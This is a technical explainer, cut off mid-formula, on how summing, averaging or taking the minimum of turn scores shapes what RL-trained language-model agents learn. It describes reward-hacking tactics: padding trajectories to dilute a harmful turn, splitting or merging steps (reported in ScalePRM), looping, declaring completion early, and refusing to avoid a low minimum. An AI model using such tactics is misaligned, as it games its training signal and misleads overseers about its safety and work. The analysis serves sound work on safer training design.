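# Scoring long agent trajectories by their worst turn or by their average turn

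## Turn scores and the number that summarises a trajectory

Reinforcement learning trains a system by scoring what it does and making the actions that led to high scores more likely. Developers now use it to train AI agents, which are programs, usually built around a large language model, that carry out a task by writing messages, calling tools such as a search engine, and reading the results. A task can take anywhere from two or three actions to hundreds. Even if every action gets its own score, the training algorithm usually needs one number for the whole attempt, and developers must choose how to compute it. They commonly use the sum or the average. They can also use the minimum, which scores the attempt by its worst action. The choice matters especially for safety, because a single leaked password or dangerous answer can do more harm than many good actions can make up for.

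A *turn* is one action of the agent (a message, a tool call or a reasoning step) together with what comes back. A *trajectory* is the sequence of turns from the start of a task to its end. The *turn score* $r_t$ is the number that a rule, a person or a model assigns to turn $t$, and higher scores are better. An *aggregation* is a function that combines all the turn scores of one trajectory into one number, the *trajectory return*.

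### From turns to a change in the model

Wang and Ammanabrolu (2025), in *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-Turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, describe the training loop using TextWorld, a text adventure game. The agent reads the history, which contains the task and all earlier commands and replies, and issues a command such as "go south". The game returns a line of text ("You are in front of a garden") and a numerical reward. The command and reply are added to the history, and the next turn begins. The language model that chooses the commands is called the *policy*. It is written $\pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$, the probability of action $a_t$ given the history $h_t$, where $\theta$ are the model's adjustable weights. Because the policy samples its actions from these probabilities, the same task can yield a different trajectory each time.

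Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, train models that read both images and text to stay safe in conversations of up to ten turns. A second model, the Safety Tutor, scores each response and then writes the next user message as an attack adapted to that response, so a weak early answer changes the attacks that follow.

Once a batch of trajectories is complete, a *policy gradient* adjusts the weights:

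$$\Delta\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{t=1}^{n} A_t \,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

The gradient term is the direction to move the weights to make action $a_t$ more likely. The factor $A_t$ is the *advantage*, which measures how much better a turn or trajectory did than a baseline. The update makes the action more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), subtracting a baseline that does not depend on the action makes the update less noisy without changing its expected value.

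Much recent work on language models takes its baseline from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The policy makes several attempts at the same task, and each attempt competes with the others. If attempt $k$ has return $R^{(k)}$, its advantage is

$$A^{(k)} = \frac{R^{(k)} - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and the standard deviation run over the group. This saves the cost of training a further network to predict returns. Hu and colleagues use a simpler version and subtract the mean without dividing. In either case every turn of an attempt receives the same advantage, whatever it contributed. Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing Multi-Turn Reasoning in LLM Agents via Fine-Grained Reward Structure*, criticise GRPO on this ground and propose advantages that differ from turn to turn. Deciding how much each turn contributed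 to the return is the problem of *credit assignment*, and it is separate from the choice of aggregation, although the two interact.

### Where turn scores come from

Many agents are trained without turn scores. In *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), the agent receives a single reward when the interaction ends, so there are no turn scores to aggregate. Wei and colleagues distinguish this *terminal* reward from two richer kinds. A *per-turn* reward arrives after each turn. A *delayed* reward is the (discounted) sum of the intermediate and final rewards, given at the end, so it already includes a choice of how to aggregate them.

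For chains of reasoning, turn scores usually come from a *process reward model*, which is trained to score each step of an answer instead of only the end result. *VersaPRM* (2025) defines it as a function that takes an answer of $k$ steps and returns $k$ numbers between 0 and 1, one for the correctness of each step. These models are typically trained on labels for individual steps, such as correct, neutral or incorrect.

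Agents that talk to users and call tools need broader criteria. In *CM2* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions for each turn, with weights that add up to 1. A judge model then decides which items pass, and the turn score is the total weight of those items. Hu and colleagues instead have the Safety Tutor give whole-number marks for safety, usefulness and faithfulness, and convert the weighted sum of those marks into a score between 0 and 1.

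How scores should be combined depends on what they measure. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) distinguishes scores that estimate whether a step is correct from those that estimate the chance of reaching the right answer from that step onwards. Developers produce these forecasts by completing the answer many times from the same point and counting successes. Taking the product or the minimum is reasonable for judgements of correctness but less so for forecasts, because successive forecasts depend on one another and the last one already reflects the whole solution. The definitions below assume that each score is a judgement of the turn itself.

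### The aggregations by formula

Let a trajectory have $n$ turns with scores $r_1, \dots, r_n$, and let $r_{(1)} \le r_{(2)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$ be the same scores sorted from lowest to highest.

The *sum*, $\sum_t r_t$, is the default in reinforcement learning, often with a discount factor $\gamma \le 1$ that shrinks later scores, as in $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. Work on language models usually sets $\gamma$ to 1. *DeepSeekMath* also uses a sum in its step-scored form of GRPO, where the advantage at any point in an answer is the sum of the normalised scores of the current and later steps. The *average-turn return*, $\frac{1}{n}\sum_t r_t$, divides the plain sum by the number of turns, which removes the direct dependence on length. One of the training variants of Zhang and colleagues uses the average of the checklist scores over turns as the return.

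The *worst-turn return* is $\min_t r_t = r_{(1)}$. *Tackling Decision Processes with Non-Cumulative Objectives using Reinforcement Learning* (Nägele, Olle and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of network routing, where a path carries only as much data as its lowest-bandwidth link allows, so the sum of the links' bandwidths doesn't measure the path's capacity. *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) applies the minimum to mathematical reasoning, where one false step can invalidate a proof.

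The *product*, $\prod_t r_t$, is closely related to the minimum. *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) uses it with a strict checker that scores each step 0 or 1, so one error gives the whole answer a score of 0. The product and the minimum are identical when every score is 0 or 1, but they can differ when scores fall in between. For example, ten turns at 0.7 have a minimum of 0.7 and a product of about 0.03.

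Two further aggregations use the low end of the sorted list without relying only on the worst turn. The *lower-quantile return* is $r_{(k)}$, the $k$-th lowest score, where $k$ is a fixed share of the number of turns. With ten turns and a share of one fifth, it is the second-lowest score. The *lower-tail mean* is the average of the $k$ lowest scores, $\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_{(i)}$. The two are easy to confuse, but when the scores below $r_{(k)}$ get worse, only the lower-tail mean changes.

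A *soft minimum* is a weighted average in which low scores get more weight. Cheng and colleagues use

$$\sum_{t=1}^{n} w_t r_t, \qquad w_t = \frac{e^{-r_t/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{-r_j/T}}$$

with a temperature $T$ that sets how strongly the lowest scores dominate. As $T$ approaches zero, all the weight moves to the worst turn and the formula becomes the minimum. As $T$ grows very large, the weights become equal and it becomes the average.

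The *blended return* mixes the two directly:

$$\lambda \min_t r_t + (1-\lambda)\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} r_t, \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

Hu and colleagues train on this return. Earlier, when selecting example conversations for the model to imitate, they keep the two parts separate. A conversation passes only if its lowest safety mark clears one threshold and its average helpfulness mark clears another.

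This list is not complete. *VersaPRM* also considers the score of the last step alone, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* mentions weighted sums that favour later steps.

### One example, several rankings

Suppose an agent attempts the same task three times and takes ten turns each time. Trajectory A scores 0.7 on every turn. Trajectory B scores 0.95 on nine turns and 0.05 on one. Trajectory C scores 0.9 on eight turns and 0.4 on two.

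| Aggregation | A | B | C | Order, best first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7.0 | 8.6 | 8.0 | B, C, A |
| Average | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.80 | B, C, A |
| Minimum | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.40 | A, C, B |
| Product | 0.028 | 0.032 | 0.069 | C, B, A |
| Second-lowest score | 0.70 | 0.95 | 0.40 | B, A, C |
| Mean of the two lowest | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.40 | A, B, C |
| Soft minimum, $T = 0.1$ | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.41 | A, C, B |
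| Blended, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.60 | A, C, B |

The sum and the average give the same ranking here only because the trajectories are equally long. B comes first by the average, last by the minimum, and first again by the second-lowest score, which leaves out its one terrible turn. Averaging the two lowest scores includes that turn and drops B to second place.

The settings matter as much as the choice of formula. At $T = 1$ the soft minimum is about 0.76 for B and 0.75 for C, both higher than for A. With scores between 0 and 1, the soft minimum at that temperature is therefore much closer to an average than to a minimum. The blended return ranks A, B and C as the average does when $\lambda$ is below about 0.15, and as the minimum does when $\lambda$ is above 0.25. Between those values it ranks C first, which neither the average nor the minimum does.

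None of these orders is correct in itself. B is probably the best of the three if the 0.05 marks a clumsy search query that the agent repaired on the next turn, but it is the worst if the 0.05 marks the deletion of a customer's files. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) make the same point in *Recursive Reward Aggregation* with three paths through a small artificial environment, where the preferred path changes with the aggregation even though the rewards stay fixed.

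How the attempts rank directly affects training. If A, B and C form a GRPO group and we subtract the group mean from each attempt's score, as Hu and colleagues do, the average gives advantages of −0.09 for A, +0.07 for B and +0.01 for C. The update then makes all ten of B's actions more likely, including the one that scored 0.05. The minimum gives advantages of +0.32, −0.33 and +0.02, so the update makes all ten of B's actions less likely, including the nine good ones.

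### Three different minima

Papers on cautious training use the word "minimum" for at least three operations, and a method that protects against one kind of failure may do nothing about another.

The *minimum over turns* is the worst-turn return, the lowest turn score within one trajectory. The *minimum over trajectories* is the lowest return among all the trajectories the agent might produce. If an agent produces trajectory B every time, its expected worst-turn return is 0.05, but its worst trajectory has a return of 0.86 when each trajectory's return is its average turn score. If an agent instead scores 1.0 on every turn in nine attempts out of ten and 0 on every turn in the tenth, its expected worst-turn return is 0.9, but its worst trajectory has a return of 0. The expected worst-turn return is therefore the better measure for someone worried about routine lapses in otherwise good work,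 and the minimum over trajectories is better for someone worried about a rare total breakdown. The strict minimum over trajectories is hard to estimate in practice because a sample may not contain the worst case. A common substitute is CVaR (conditional value at risk), which here is the average return of the worst trajectories, taken as a fixed share of the total.

The *minimum over scorers* takes the lowest of several scores for the same thing. If three judges give one turn 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the turn's score is 0.2. This step comes before the aggregation over turns. The same method can apply to a whole trajectory. *Empowering Multi-Turn Tool-Integrated Agentic Reasoning with Group Turn Policy Optimization* (2025) describes a common reward of the form min(accuracy, format), which compares two scores for the trajectory rather than the scores of different turns. The format score is 0 if the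 trajectory contains a formatting error and 1 otherwise, so a correct answer in a faulty format gets a reward of 0.

The *SaFeR-Steer* return uses a minimum over turns, but each turn score is already a weighted sum of safety, usefulness and faithfulness. With equal weights and marks rescaled to the range from 0 to 1, a turn with 0.1 for safety and full marks for the other two would score 0.7, the same as a turn with 0.7 on all three. Taking the minimum over turns can't separate the two, because the weighted sum has already hidden the low safety mark. A developer who wants every turn to be safe has to take the minimum over the safety marks alone, or score each turn by the lowest of its three marks before taking the minimum over turns.

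The update rules of GRPO and its predecessor, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), also contain a "min". It limits how far a single update can move the policy and does not affect how turn scores combine.

### The general objective

Two choices are therefore open, one inside each trajectory and one across trajectories. Written together, training looks for the policy that achieves

$$\max_\theta \; \rho_{\tau \sim \pi_\theta}\big[\,F(r_1, \dots, r_n)\,\big]$$

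Here $\tau$ is a trajectory that the policy produces, $F$ is the aggregation over its turns, and $\rho$ is a *risk measure*, a function that turns the distribution of returns over many trajectories into one number. The simplest is the expected value $\mathbb{E}$, the average over trajectories. Standard reinforcement learning takes $\rho = \mathbb{E}$ and lets $F$ be the sum. Nägele and colleagues keep the expected value and allow $F$ to be any function of the rewards. Cheng and colleagues maximise $\mathbb{E}[\min_t r_t]$, and Hu and colleagues maximise the expected blended return. All of these objectives therefore average across trajectories, however strictly they score the turns within each one. The opposite combination, an average over turns with CVaR across trajectories, guards against bad trajectories but tolerates an isolated bad turn in each.

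Tang and colleagues distinguish the expected value of the aggregated rewards from the aggregation of the expected rewards. The two are equal for a sum, because expected values add up, but they can differ widely for a minimum. Suppose an agent takes two turns, scoring 1 and then 0 in half of its trajectories, and 0 and then 1 in the other half. Each turn has an expected score of 0.5, so the minimum of the expected scores is 0.5. But every trajectory contains a 0, so the expected worst-turn return is 0. A chart of the mean score at each turn would show a steady 0.5, even though the agent fails completely on one turn in every trajectory.

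## What each aggregation rewards, derived from its formula

Training moves an agent towards whatever raises its return. If every turn score is correct, any bad behaviour that training still encourages comes from the aggregation, and we can derive it from the formula. It helps to ask whether good turns can make up for a bad one, how adding a turn changes the return, and what the agent can still gain or lose after a bad turn.

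The baseline in the table is an agent that works for 100 turns and scores 0.9 on each. In the other three cases, one turn scores 0, two turns score 0, or one turn scores 0 and the agent then takes 20 extra harmless turns that score 0.9 each.

| Aggregation | All turns at 0.9 | One turn at 0 | Two turns at 0 | One turn at 0, plus 20 extra turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 90 | 89.1 | 88.2 | 107.1 |
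| Average | 0.900 | 0.891 | 0.882 | 0.8925 |
| Minimum | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lower quantile, share of 5% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Mean of the lowest 5% | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| Soft minimum, $T = 0.1$ | 0.900 | 0.011 | 0.005 | 0.013 |
| Blended, $\lambda = 0.5$ | 0.900 | 0.4455 | 0.4410 | 0.4463 |

### The average lets good turns pay for a bad one

Suppose the failure is a shortcut that makes the rest of the work go slightly better, such as copying a password into a shared file so that later commands run without interruption. That turn scores 0 instead of 0.9, which lowers the average over 100 turns by 0.009. If the shortcut raises the score of each of the other 99 turns by 0.01, they add 0.0099 to the average. The average rises by 0.0009 overall, so training on it makes the leak more likely. In a ten-turn task, the same leak lowers the average by 0.09 and the other nine turns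 add only 0.009, so training discourages it.

If one turn's score falls by $d$ and each of the other $n-1$ scores rises by $g$, the average rises when $(n-1)g > d$. With the numbers above, that takes at least 92 turns. The sum has the same threshold if the number of turns is fixed.

*MTDrive* (2026), which trains a model for autonomous driving over several turns, tries to prevent such trades by crediting each turn with its own score instead of giving all turns the same advantage.

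The average also allows *dilution*, in which the agent makes a bad turn matter less by surrounding it with harmless ones. Adding a turn with score $s$ to $n$ turns with average $m$ changes the average by

$$\frac{s-m}{n+1}$$

so any turn that scores above the current average raises it. An agent with nine turns at 0.9 and one at 0 has an average of 0.81. If it goes on for another 90 harmless turns at 0.9, the average climbs to 0.891. The harm is the same as before, but its weight has fallen from a tenth to a hundredth. The extra turns don't need to achieve anything. Re-reading a file or confirming a setting will do, provided that the scorer gives 0.9 to a harmless action.

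Averaging can also discourage difficult but necessary turns. A step that will probably score 0.7 lowers the return of an agent that has averaged 0.9 so far, but raises the return of one that has averaged 0.5. An agent therefore still has a reason to continue after a failure, but its incentive to pad is as strong as its incentive to repair the failure. Where extra steps score badly, averaging favours short trajectories. Tang and colleagues trained an agent on average reward in a small grid, where each step carried a small penalty and reaching the goal earned a positive reward, and the agent learned an efficient route.

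One remedy for dilution is to divide the summed turn scores by a number that the agent can't influence, such as the planned number of turns. Zhang and colleagues take their user messages from a reference conversation, so the agent can't add rounds to it. It can still cut the conversation short, because the training run ends when the agent fails a required checklist item. If a ten-turn conversation stops at the third turn with scores of 1, 1 and 0.5, the average over the turns reached is 0.83, higher than for a complete conversation that scores 0.8 on every turn. Dividing by the ten planned turns gives 0.25 instead. When the agent decides how long to work, however, dividing by a constant gives a rescaled sum, which creates the same incentives about length as the sum itself.

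### The sum rewards or punishes length

Adding a turn changes the sum by that turn's score. If scores are always positive, each extra turn raises the sum, and if they are always negative, each extra turn lowers it. Nothing is added after the trajectory ends, so ending it is equivalent to scoring 0 on every later turn, even if the developer didn't intend this.

*DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, isolates the effect in a task with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or enter the third and end the episode. It should stay if every step earns +1 and leave if every step earns −1. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) uses the effect deliberately. It makes all rewards negative in its landing task, where ending the episode usually means success, so that the agent has no reason to prolong the flight.

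More often the effect is accidental. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) traced failures of imitation learning to it. In the methods the paper examined, a classifier scores how closely each action resembles an expert's, and one common formula converts that score into a reward that is never negative. In the paper's example, the expert goes from a start state through a middle state to a goal, while another path steps back from the middle to the start once before finishing. With a fully trained classifier, the reward is about 0.3 for the move to the middle, 0.477 for the move to the goal and close to 0 for the step back. At a discount factor of 0.99, the direct path returns about 0.77 and the detour about 1.06, so the agent learns to loop.

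Jena, Agrawal and Sycara (2020) worked out how general this is in *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions*. They considered an agent that copies the expert until the last step, then alternates indefinitely between an action that earns nothing and one that earns a reward instead of finishing. This loop earns more than finishing whenever the discount factor is above about 0.618, which includes the usual setting of 1 for language models.

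They also tested negative rewards in small grid tasks with several ways to end. In one, the agent should open a red door and then a blue one, but the episode ends as soon as the blue door opens. Agents trained on negative rewards settled on poor policies in tasks of this kind. In the simplest tasks, where reaching the goal was the only way to end early, agents learned to reach it even when every step gave the same negative reward, because reaching it ended the penalties.

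These incentives apply directly to language models. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model's own policy determines the length of its response, whereas in classic reinforcement learning the environment usually decides when an episode ends. The paper describes a boat-racing game in which the agent kept circling a small area to collect the same items and never finished the race.

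Positive scores also let an agent make up for a failure by adding harmless turns, which is worse for safety than looping. A turn that scores 0 instead of 0.9 lowers the total by 0.9, and one extra harmless turn makes up for it. In the table, the agent with a failure and 20 turns of padding gets 107.1, while the agent that never failed gets 90. Under the average, padding could only shrink the loss. A discount factor below 1 limits the gain from padding but doesn't reverse it. At 0.99, an endless run of turns at 0.9 still adds up to 90.

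Kostrikov and colleagues addressed this by learning a separate reward for the state after an episode ends, so that ending no longer counts as 0 by default. Jena and colleagues objected that this doesn't distinguish a successful ending from other endings, and proposed rewards that can be positive or negative. For turn scores between 0 and 1, a developer can get a similar effect by subtracting a constant, say 0.8, from every turn, so that only turns scoring above 0.8 add to the return. If the constant is too high, the agent gets a higher return by stopping than by continuing a difficult task whose necessary turns score 0.7.

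The sum has one property that matters for safety, which is that earlier turns contribute a fixed amount to the total. A second harm therefore lowers the total as much as the first, and an action that repairs the damage adds its full score at any point.

### The minimum blocks compensation but favours stopping

Nägele and colleagues rewrite each aggregation as a running total of the changes that successive turns make to it. If $m_{t-1}$ is the lowest score before turn $t$, the change under the minimum is

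$$\min(0,\; r_t - m_{t-1})$$

This is never positive, so no number of good turns can make up for a bad one, and the password leak lowers the return by 0.9 in a task of any length. But every turn after the first also risks lowering the return. If scores are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, the expected lowest score over $n$ turns is $1/(n+1)$, which is 0.5 for one turn, about 0.09 for ten and about 0.01 for 100. The product penalizes extra turns more, since even a turn scored 0.9 reduces the return by a tenth.

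An agent can therefore improve its worst-turn return by doing less. Suppose a polite refusal scores 0.8 as a turn, and a 20-turn attempt completes the task with a worst turn of 0.7. The minimum ranks the refusal first, even if both scores are correct. Quality above the worst turn also has no effect on the minimum. In a 100-turn trajectory, raising the worst turn from 0.70 to 0.71 raises the score even if the other 99 turns drop from 0.95 to 0.71.

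The caution can be useful. In a simulated spacecraft landing, Tang and colleagues found that an agent trained on the minimum reward descended carefully and avoided sudden changes of thrust. An agent trained on a different cautious objective, the sum of the rewards minus their variance, stayed in the air until the mission ended. The variance term penalised the extreme rewards from good landings as well as those from crashes.

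The obvious remedy for inaction is to add a *completion reward*, a bonus for finishing the task, to the minimum turn score. The bonus has to depend on a check of the result. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025), which trains agents to navigate screens, reports that an agent rewarded mainly on its last turn learned to declare its task complete too early.

A second problem arises after a bad turn. If a turn scores 0.2, the minimum stays at 0.2 as long as every later turn scores between 0.2 and 1. Restoring the deleted files doesn't raise it, nor does deleting a second set of equal value lower it. As Cheng and colleagues note, steps after the worst one contribute nothing to the objective. The minimum alone doesn't push the agent towards further harm, but adding a completion reward can. After the first failure, the agent can gain more reward only by completing the task, and it can do so through any harm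 no worse than the first without lowering the minimum.

Under worst-turn scoring, a bad turn can make the agent more careful to avoid an even worse one. Nägele and colleagues give a two-turn example in which the first score is 1 or −1 with equal probability. On the second turn, one of the two available actions scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 otherwise. After a first score of 1, this gamble has an expected minimum of 0.7 and is the better choice. After −1, its expected minimum is −1.1, and the agent should take the other action, because a score of 1 can no longer raise the minimum but a score of −2 would still lower it.

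#### What a blend or a soft minimum repairs

With the blended return, later turns still affect the score after a failure. Even a modest weight on the minimum also prevents a gain from trading one bad turn for slight improvements in the others. If the other turns can rise from 0.9 to at most 1, accepting a turn at 0 never raises the return, whatever the task length, once $\lambda$ reaches 0.1. However, later turns affect the return after a failure only through the average, so each has little effect in a long task. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a second turn at 0 lowers the return by 0.045 in a ten-turn task and 0.0045 in a 100-turn task. A developer who needs a constant penalty for each repeated harm can combine the minimum with a count of harmful turns instead of an average.

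The soft minimum gives every turn some weight, but its temperature has to suit the trajectory's length. Suppose one turn scores 0.5, the others score 0.9, and $T = 0.1$. Over ten turns the soft minimum is 0.56, fairly close to the true minimum. Over 100 turns it is 0.76, because the good turns together outweigh the bad one. A temperature chosen on short answers can therefore let good turns dilute a bad one in long trajectories.

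The weighted-average formula that Cheng and colleagues use has a further oddity. Its slope with respect to one turn score is

$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial r_t} = w_t\left(1 - \frac{r_t - F}{T}\right)$$

where $F$ is the soft minimum itself. The slope is negative for any turn that scores more than $T$ above $F$. With one turn at 0 and 99 at 0.9, raising the 99 good turns to 1.0 lowers the return from 0.011 to 0.004, because better turns lose weight and leave more of it on the failure. The amounts are small, but the direction is wrong. The form $-T\log\big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_t e^{-r_t/T}\big)$ avoids this, since its slope is simply $w_t$, which is always positive. It is a mirrored, rescaled version of the log-sum-exp that appears among Tang and colleagues' aggregations.

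### A quantile gives the agent an allowance of bad turns

With 100 turns and a share of 5%, the lower-quantile return is the fifth-lowest score. The four turns below it can be arbitrarily bad without lowering the return, which is why the quantile row of the table never changes. This protects a good trajectory's score from one clumsy turn, but also from a catastrophic one.

The allowance grows with length, so diluting bad turns with harmless ones can raise the return abruptly. Suppose five of the 100 turns score 0 and the rest score 0.9. The return is the fifth-lowest score, which is 0. If the agent adds 20 harmless turns that also score 0.9, the same 5% share corresponds to the sixth-lowest of 120 scores, and the return jumps to 0.9. Once the bad turns exceed the allowance, the agent is in much the same position as under the minimum. If ten of the 100 turns score 0, repairing one or adding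 an eleventh leaves the return at 0.

The lower-tail mean penalizes each additional harmful turn until the tail is full. When the tail holds five turns, one turn at 0 among 100 lowers the score by 0.18, twenty times as much as under the average, and a second lowers it by another 0.18. Padding still helps a little, because a longer trajectory has a longer tail. If the developer fixes the number of turns in the tail, say at the five lowest for any trajectory longer than five turns, padding no longer helps, but the score again rewards stopping early, as the minimum does.

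### Spreading harm and moving the boundaries between turns

When a trajectory is scored by its minimum, an agent can raise its return by spreading the same harm over more turns, even if every turn is scored correctly. Suppose an agent copies 1,000 customer records to the wrong place in a ten-turn trajectory, and each turn's score falls linearly from 1 if it copies no records to 0 if it copies all 1,000. If the agent copies everything in one turn, the minimum is 0. If it copies 100 records in each turn, the minimum is 0.9. The average is 0.9 in both cases, so it doesn't reward either pattern over the other.

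The product limits how much an agent can gain by spreading the copying over more turns. Ten turns at 0.9 multiply to 0.35 and 100 turns at 0.99 to 0.37, and spreading it further barely raises the score. The quantile rewards concentrating the copying in one turn, because a single terrible turn falls within the share of turns it ignores. A more direct remedy for spreading is to score each turn on the total number of records copied so far. The last turn then scores 0 however the copying is divided, so the minimum is also 0. This works only when the scorer can track the harm as it accumulates, and some harm isn't visible in any single turn.

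An agent that writes its own tool calls also influences where turns begin and end, because it can put ten commands into one script or send them one at a time. Under a sum of positive scores, splitting a turn that scores 0.9 into three turns that each score 0.9 triples its value. Under the average, an agent can raise its score by splitting good work into more turns or by merging bad actions into fewer, since ten forbidden commands in one script count as one bad turn instead of ten. Neither tactic changes the minimum if each turn is scored by its worst action, because regrouping the actions doesn't change which one is the worst.

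*ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025) reports both splitting and merging of steps in a language model trained on mathematics. One of the rewards gave 40% of the weight to the share of steps that a process reward model marked correct. The language model learned to break simple operations into many small steps, and a problem that had taken 19 steps took 39 later in training. If one step is wrong in each case, the added steps alone raise the share of correct steps from 94.7% to 97.4%.

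Another of their rewards divided each step's score by the number of steps, and the model learned to put the entire solution into a single step. The division alone would be neutral, since twenty correct steps worth 1/20 each add up to 1, the same as a single correct step. But the method also subtracts the mean step score from every step before adding them up, which penalizes solutions with more steps. If that mean is 0.05, a twenty-step solution loses 1 in total, while a one-step solution loses only 0.05. Cheng and colleagues identified the same bias in one version of their own method, and to avoid it they use a baseline that works token by token (a token is a word or part of a word) and divides by a fixed maximum length. Developers can also define the step boundaries themselves instead of letting the agent choose them, for example by scoring every command separately even when several arrive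 in one script.

### When every turn is either safe or unsafe

Many safety rules allow only two scores, say 1 for a safe turn and 0 for an unsafe one. The minimum of a trajectory is then 1 if all its turns are safe and 0 otherwise, so the expected worst-turn return is the probability that a trajectory contains no unsafe turn. The sum is the number of safe turns, so it rewards padding a trajectory with extra safe turns. Scoring safe turns 0 and unsafe turns −1 removes that reward, because the sum is then minus the number of unsafe turns. The average, with the original scores, is the share of turns that are safe.

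These quantities separate quickly as tasks get longer. Suppose each turn is unsafe with probability 0.1%, independently of the others.

| Number of turns | Expected average | Expected number of unsafe turns | Probability that all turns are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.999 | 0.01 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 0.999 | 0.1 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.999 | 1 | 36.8% |

For a given failure rate per turn, the expected average is the same at every trajectory length. But to keep 99% of 100-turn trajectories free of unsafe turns, the agent would need a failure rate of about 0.01% per turn. The lower quantile is even less sensitive than the average to a few unsafe turns. With a share of 5% over 100 turns, it equals 1 whenever at most four turns are unsafe. An agent that fails on 1% of its turns therefore has an expected quantile return of about 0.997, although only 37% of its trajectories are entirely safe.

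Whether turns fail independently affects the expected minimum but not the expected sum or average. With a failure rate of 0.1% on each of 100 turns, the probability of a fully safe trajectory can lie anywhere between 90% and 99.9%. It is lowest when no trajectory contains more than one unsafe turn and highest when all the unsafe turns fall in the same trajectories. An agent that is unsafe on every turn of one trajectory in a thousand, and never otherwise, therefore has a better expected minimum than an agent with the same average whose unsafe turns are scattered. Whether it is better in practice depends on the harm. If the harm is a leaked password, a second leak adds little, so the minimum is the right measure. The number of unsafe turns is a better measure when the harm adds up, as when each unsafe turn deletes another customer's files.

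The two-valued case also gives a lower and an upper bound on the completion reward. Let the return be the minimum plus a bonus $b$ for finishing, and suppose the agent finishes half of the tasks it attempts. Refusing is safe and returns 1. Attempting a 100-turn task returns $0.905 + 0.5b$ on average, which is better than refusing only if $b$ is above 0.19. But if a task can only be finished unsafely, finishing it returns $b$, so $b$ must stay below 1 for refusal to remain the better choice.

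At 1,000 turns no such bonus exists. Attempting the task returns $0.368 + 0.5b$, which exceeds 1 only if $b$ is above about 1.26, and a bonus that large also makes an unsafe finish worthwhile. The developer can avoid this conflict by giving the bonus only when every turn was safe. An unsafe finish then returns 0 for any $b$, but the bonus must be larger, above about 3.4 if finishing and staying safe are independent. The size of the bonus also determines how much risk the agent will accept. With a bonus of 4, attempting a task returns more than refusing it whenever the chance of a fully safe trajectory is above one in three.

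## How a learner can optimise a minimum over time

An algorithm such as GRPO can maximise a minimum without special mathematics, because it uses only the returns of finished trajectories. Many other algorithms learn a *value function*, which estimates partway through a trajectory how well the rest will go. PPO commonly uses one as its baseline, and Q-learning estimates the value of every available action and picks the action with the highest value. These algorithms usually learn values through a recursion that is correct for sums but can fail for minima.

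### The Bellman equation and why a minimum breaks it

Let $s_t$ be the *state* at turn $t$, meaning everything that affects what happens next. The value $v(s_t)$ is the expected sum of the scores from that turn onwards. Richard Bellman showed that it satisfies

$$v(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r_t + \gamma\, v(s_{t+1})\,\big]$$

The value of the current state equals the expected score of this turn plus the expected value of the next state, discounted by $\gamma$. After a single turn, a learner can therefore move its estimate of $v(s_t)$ towards $r_t + \gamma v(s_{t+1})$, which is called *temporal-difference learning*. *General non-linear Bellman equations* (van Hasselt, Quan and colleagues, 2019) explains that this lets an algorithm update its estimates no matter how far into the future they reach.

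The recursion works because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values, so computing an earlier turn's value requires only one average over the future, $v(s_{t+1})$. One average isn't enough for a minimum. Suppose the current turn scores 0.5, and the worst later score will be 0 or 1 with equal probability. The expected worst later score is 0.5, which gives an estimate of min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. But half of the trajectories have a minimum of 0 and the other half a minimum of 0.5, so the true expected minimum is 0.25. The estimate is too high because it averages in the later score of 1, which can't raise a trajectory's minimum above the 0.5 already scored.

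This recursion can overrate a gamble but never underrate it, because the minimum of a score and an average is never below the average of the minima. Suppose the agent could instead take a cautious action, after which the worst later score is 0.3 or 0.4 with equal probability. The cautious action's expected minimum is 0.35, which is better than the gamble's 0.25. But the recursion values the cautious action at 0.35 and the gamble at 0.5, so the agent chooses the gamble.

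Moving the expectation outside, as in $\mathbb{E}[\min(r_t, v(s_{t+1}))]$, helps only if the next state already reveals how the gamble turned out. Then $v(s_{t+1})$ is 0 or 1, and the average is 0.25, which is correct. If the outcome is still unknown at the next state, $v(s_{t+1})$ is 0.5 and the error returns. When neither the agent nor its environment is random, there is nothing to average and the recursion is exact.

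### The maximum-reward formulation of 2020

The same difficulty arises with a maximum. Gottipati, Pathak and colleagues (2020), in *Maximum Reward Formulation in Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to design drug molecules through chains of simulated chemical reactions. A chemist needs only the best molecule found along the way, so they replaced the sum in Bellman's equation with a maximum:

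$$Q(s_t, a_t) = \mathbb{E}\big[\max\big(r_t,\; \gamma\, Q(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\big)\big]$$

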